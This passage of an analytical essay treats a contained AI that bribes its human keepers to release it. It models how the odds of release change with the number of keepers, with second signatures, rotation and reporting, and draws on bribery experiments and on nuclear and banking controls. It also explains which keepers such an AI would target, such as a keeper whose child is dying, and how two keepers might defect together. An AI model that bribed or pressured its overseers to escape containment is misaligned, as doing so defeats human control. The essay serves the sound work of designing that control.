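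The figure falls if keepers tend to accept or refuse together. If all 50 held the same view of the AI's dangers and acted on it in the same way, the chance that at least one would accept would be close to 1%. Like-minded keepers are safer when any one of them can release the AI, but more dangerous when two must agree to release it.

The simplest remedy is to have fewer keepers. With five, the chance that at least one accepts is about 5%. But the count has to include everyone who could release the AI, such as a contractor who can edit the logs, and an employer may not know how many such people there are.

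### A second signature

An employer can also require two keepers to approve anything that would give the AI more freedom. If each would accept a bribe 5% of the time, and they decide independently, both would accept 0.25% of the time.

Suppose instead that the AI has a 10% chance of being able to make a very tempting offer, which each keeper would accept half the time, and that neither would accept anything less. Each keeper still accepts 5% of the time overall, but both accept in 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of cases, ten times as often as before. An employer who knew only that each keeper had a 5% chance of accepting could not tell which of these situations it was in.

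After telling the story of the bereaved keeper Steve in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) suggests that the company could have required two people at the terminal and recorded everything that happened there. He thinks the company would still have been at risk, because the AI was so persuasive and could offer people so much of what they craved that "even group defection could be possible".

He does not work out how likely that is, but the second calculation shows why he could be right. Both keepers' decisions depend on whether the AI can deliver what it offers. If it can cure one keeper's son, it can probably do something remarkable for her colleague too. A weaker AI might be able to cure the boy but have nothing that interests the colleague, and the second signature would then be a much better defence.

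The rule is also much weaker if a corrupt keeper can choose her partner. When *q* is 1%, the chance that two particular keepers would both accept is 0.01%, but the chance that at least two out of 50 would accept is about 9%. The employer should therefore pick the second person at random for each request.

### Pairs that cheat together

These calculations assume that people behave the same way in pairs as they do alone. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the *four-eyes principle*, under which decisions are made jointly, but experiments give it little support.

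*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle on 192 people. A participant playing a briber could send up to 12 units of money to an official, who received three times as much. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16, and took 24 from either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders, which stood in for the public. The same people played together for ten rounds.

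In some sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. If the members of a pair had decided independently, pairs would have completed about 6%. Pairs actually completed 47% when each official received as much as a single official would, and 42% when they had to split the bribe.

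Schikora concludes that pairs were better at finding the most profitable strategy, which was to do the favour to encourage the briber to pay again. In the messages, talk of profit displaced arguments for considering other people. A deal also failed if an official took the bribe and did nothing, so some of the difference may be because pairs kept corrupt promises more reliably. Such reliability matters less when the AI wants one large favour than when it wants a long series of small ones. The officials had no way to report a bribe or each other, which removes much of the reason for having a second person.

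*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) found a similar effect with dice. One player rolled a die in private and reported a number, then a second player did the same. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Honest pairs would have matched in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported a match in 81.5%. People who played both roles alone reported a match in 55%.

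The partners seem to have encouraged each other. In five pairs, the first player reported a six in all 20 rounds, and the second player in each of those pairs always reported a match. Only five of the other 15 second players always did. A keeper may likewise find it easier to break a rule after seeing a colleague break it openly.

The share of matches fell to about 42% when the second player got €1 a round whatever happened, and fixing the first player's pay had almost the same effect. An employer that requires two approvals should therefore avoid giving both keepers the same bonus for a fast launch. One of them could instead work for an outside auditor for a fixed fee.

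Weisel and Shalvi got much the same results in Britain, where doubling the payments made no difference. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, other researchers repeated the main version and found a similar but smaller effect.

*Collaborative Dishonesty*, a review by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, covers 123 results from such experiments, with 10,923 participants. People cheated together more when they could earn more, and less when a third party would suffer. A bribe from an AI would combine a very large reward with possible harm to many people, so the review doesn't show which would matter more to a pair of keepers.

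The choice of partner also matters. People cheat together more when they resemble each other, as Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues (2020) report in *Similarity increases collaborative cheating*. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023), participants could overstate their performance, and a leader chose how often to check. Participants judged leaders who checked less often to be more moral and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This happened when cheating benefited both the participant and the leader, but not when it was at the leader's expense. Two keepers who have broken minor rules together may therefore trust each other more and find it easier to agree on a larger breach.

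None of this shows that one keeper is safer than two. Even where joint decisions increased corruption, the second person could have used a veto. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples in discussing standard practices that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. For AI companies, the evidence is mostly a reason not to pair friends who share a bonus and work together for years.

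### Moving keepers around

Regular rotation would stop keepers from getting too used to each other, or to the AI. In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate officials in posts at risk of corruption, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a bribery game.

In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official a bribe. If the official accepted, there was a 0.3% chance that both would lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm, cost the official a little and took money from the other 16 participants. Some firms dealt with the same official throughout, while others met a random one each round.

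With random partners, the average bribe fell by 43.7%, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials were no more likely to turn down a bribe. Rotation worked because firms offered less and officials who took a bribe returned the favour less often.

Later experiments broadly agree. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to repaying any bribe they took. Under rotation, firms offered bribes as often as before, but officials accepted fewer.

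Rotating keepers would probably help for similar reasons if the briber were an AI. An AI that hardly knew a keeper would be taking a bigger gamble if it cured her child in advance. Rotation would also leave less time for affection to develop. But moving a keeper from one copy of a model to another may achieve little if she regards both copies as the same AI.

Rotation can also make it more likely that at least one keeper will accept a bribe, because the AI meets more keepers. Abbink's game could not show this, because the number of officials a firm met didn't matter in it. Suppose an AI deals with five keepers in a year, each with a 1% chance of accepting a bribe. The chance that at least one would accept is about 5%. If rotation brings the AI into contact with 50 keepers and cuts each one's chance by two thirds, about as much as it cut corrupt decisions in the experiment, the chance that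 at least one would accept rises to about 15%. An employer would do better to move a small group of keepers between several AIs than to keep bringing in new people.

Abbink also warns that rotation is expensive, because officials have to learn new work each time. A keeper who has just arrived may not notice that an AI is behaving oddly. Customs services nevertheless move officials between offices at regular intervals to stop them from forming corrupt relationships with local traders, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

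### What happens when a keeper reports

The reasoning so far applies when a keeper who refuses an offer does not report it. If she does report it, her employer can suspend the AI before it approaches anyone else.

Let *r* now be the *reporting rate*, the probability that a keeper who receives an offer tells her principal. Suppose that the AI approaches keepers one at a time until somebody accepts or reports. The first keeper accepts with probability *q* or reports with probability *r*. If she does neither, the AI is back where it started. The probability *P* that an acceptance comes before a report therefore satisfies

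*P* = *q* + (1 − *q* − *r*) × *P*,

which gives

*P* = *q*/(*q* + *r*).

| Chance that a keeper accepts | 60% would report | 40% would report | 10% would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 33% | 67% |

The formula leaves out the number of keepers because it assumes there are enough of them that one will eventually accept or report. With a 1% chance of acceptance and a 60% reporting rate, the AI's chance of success is 1.6% whether it has 50 keepers or 200. Without reporting, it is 39% with 50 keepers and 87% with 200.

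This is a good answer to the argument's last premise, but it depends heavily on whom the AI approaches. A keeper whose son is dying may be much more likely to accept, and less likely to report, because reporting could end the son's only chance. If *q* is 20% and *r* is 40% for such keepers, the AI succeeds 33% of the time. That is about 20 times as often as with ordinary keepers, so the choice of keeper matters more than the number of keepers.

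A larger staff still increases the risk indirectly, because it is more likely to include someone whose loved one is dying. If 2% of keepers each year learn that a loved one is dying, a staff of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one such keeper in any year, and a staff of 200 a 98% chance. Reassigning these keepers would leave the AI with colleagues who would probably report a bribe offer.

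Reporting also makes a second signature more useful. If release takes two keepers and the AI has to find them one after the other, its chance of success is roughly the square of the figure in the table, or 0.03% for the ordinary keepers and 11% for the desperate ones. A report from the second keeper would also expose the first.

The formula holds only if a report stops the AI in time. A report that sits unread over a weekend doesn't protect anyone, so the employer needs someone on duty at all times who can suspend access immediately. It also needs more than one person who can receive reports, in case one of them has accepted a bribe.

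### Getting keepers to report

Expecting to be reported can deter someone from offering a bribe. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. People bribed substantially less when a monitor might detect, report and punish them, because they expected the monitor to expose them. An AI that expects its keepers to report it might not offer bribes at all, particularly if a report would lead to its retraining.

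The main obstacle is that a keeper may refuse an offer but not report it, because she fears that her employer will suspect her or isn't sure the AI meant it. In the table, if the chance of acceptance stays at 1%, a fall in the reporting rate from 60% to 10% makes the AI more than five times as likely to succeed.

A reward for reporting could help, and so could immunity for keepers who have already done something wrong. Maria Bigoni and colleagues tested both in a 2012 experiment on price-fixing, which resembles bribery in that each participant can betray the others. Immunity for members who reported their cartel deterred some cartels from forming, but made those that did form more stable. When members could also earn a reward, they reported cartels systematically, and prices fell.

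In 2011, the economist Kaushik Basu proposed that people should be free to report officials who demand bribes for services the public is entitled to, without being punished for having paid. *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), an experiment on this proposal, found that it could reduce corruption significantly, but less so when reporting paid the victim little or when officials could retaliate. A contained AI has little power to retaliate against a keeper who reports it, but her manager may have considerable power to do so if the report delays a launch.

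In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib suggests forgiving people who admit their own part in a group's dishonesty. Forgiveness would be especially useful when the AI can't take back what it gives. If a keeper could accept a cure for her son, report the AI and keep her job, the AI would gain nothing by curing him first. It would have to ask her to help it first and trust it to cure him afterwards.

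Keepers may feel safer accepting a bribe if they know they can confess later. The employer could limit forgiveness to those who report before the AI has gained anything important. Forgiveness should still cover small breaches that a keeper admits quickly, because someone who has approved one improper request may otherwise think it is too late to confess. The employer can't promise immunity from prosecution, which only prosecutors could grant.

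### Missile crews and bank staff

The people who guard nuclear weapons have used these defences for decades. The US Air Force requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works near a nuclear weapon, and each has to know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A second person who merely signs whatever a colleague has prepared would not meet that standard.

Two officers in an underground control centre operate America's Minuteman missiles, and both have to turn their keys for a launch. They also need codes that they don't have until a launch order arrives, so corrupting both officers would not be enough. An AI company could similarly require a code held by a separate organisation to use the widest permissions.

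These officers are also in a reliability programme that continues after the initial vetting and requires them to report problems in their own and their colleagues' lives that could affect their work. Commanders can temporarily take someone off nuclear duty without treating it as a punishment. An employer would need something close to this for a keeper with a sick child.

Even so, a group of vetted people can break the rules together. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to monthly proficiency tests. It eventually suspected about half of the base's launch officers of cheating or of knowing about it and not reporting it. Many believed they needed perfect scores for promotion, so they shared a reason to cheat and a reason not to report anyone. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident while looking into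 a drugs case.

Nobody had bribed these officers, and cheating on a test is far less serious than misusing a weapon. But the case shows how wrong an employer could be to multiply small probabilities together. It also shows that people with a formal duty to report can very rarely do so.

Banks protect money with similar rules. Two employees may each know half of the combination to a vault, and one employee enters a large payment while another approves it. Regulators also encourage banks to make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave each year. Many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden, so they may be discovered when somebody else does the job. An AI company could likewise require its keepers to take leave and have a colleague review their recent approvals while they are away.

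Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson lost more than £800 million in Singapore. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide his losses from his superiors. An evaluator who tested an AI and also controlled the only record of the results could hide them in much the same way.

A second approval also means little if the first approver is the second one's boss. When Shan Hanes sent his Kansas bank's money to cryptocurrency fraudsters, he needed his staff to process the transfers. They did so even though the transfers broke the bank's limits, because he was the chief executive and they were used to trusting him. The second signature on a keeper's request should therefore come from someone whose career the keeper does not control.
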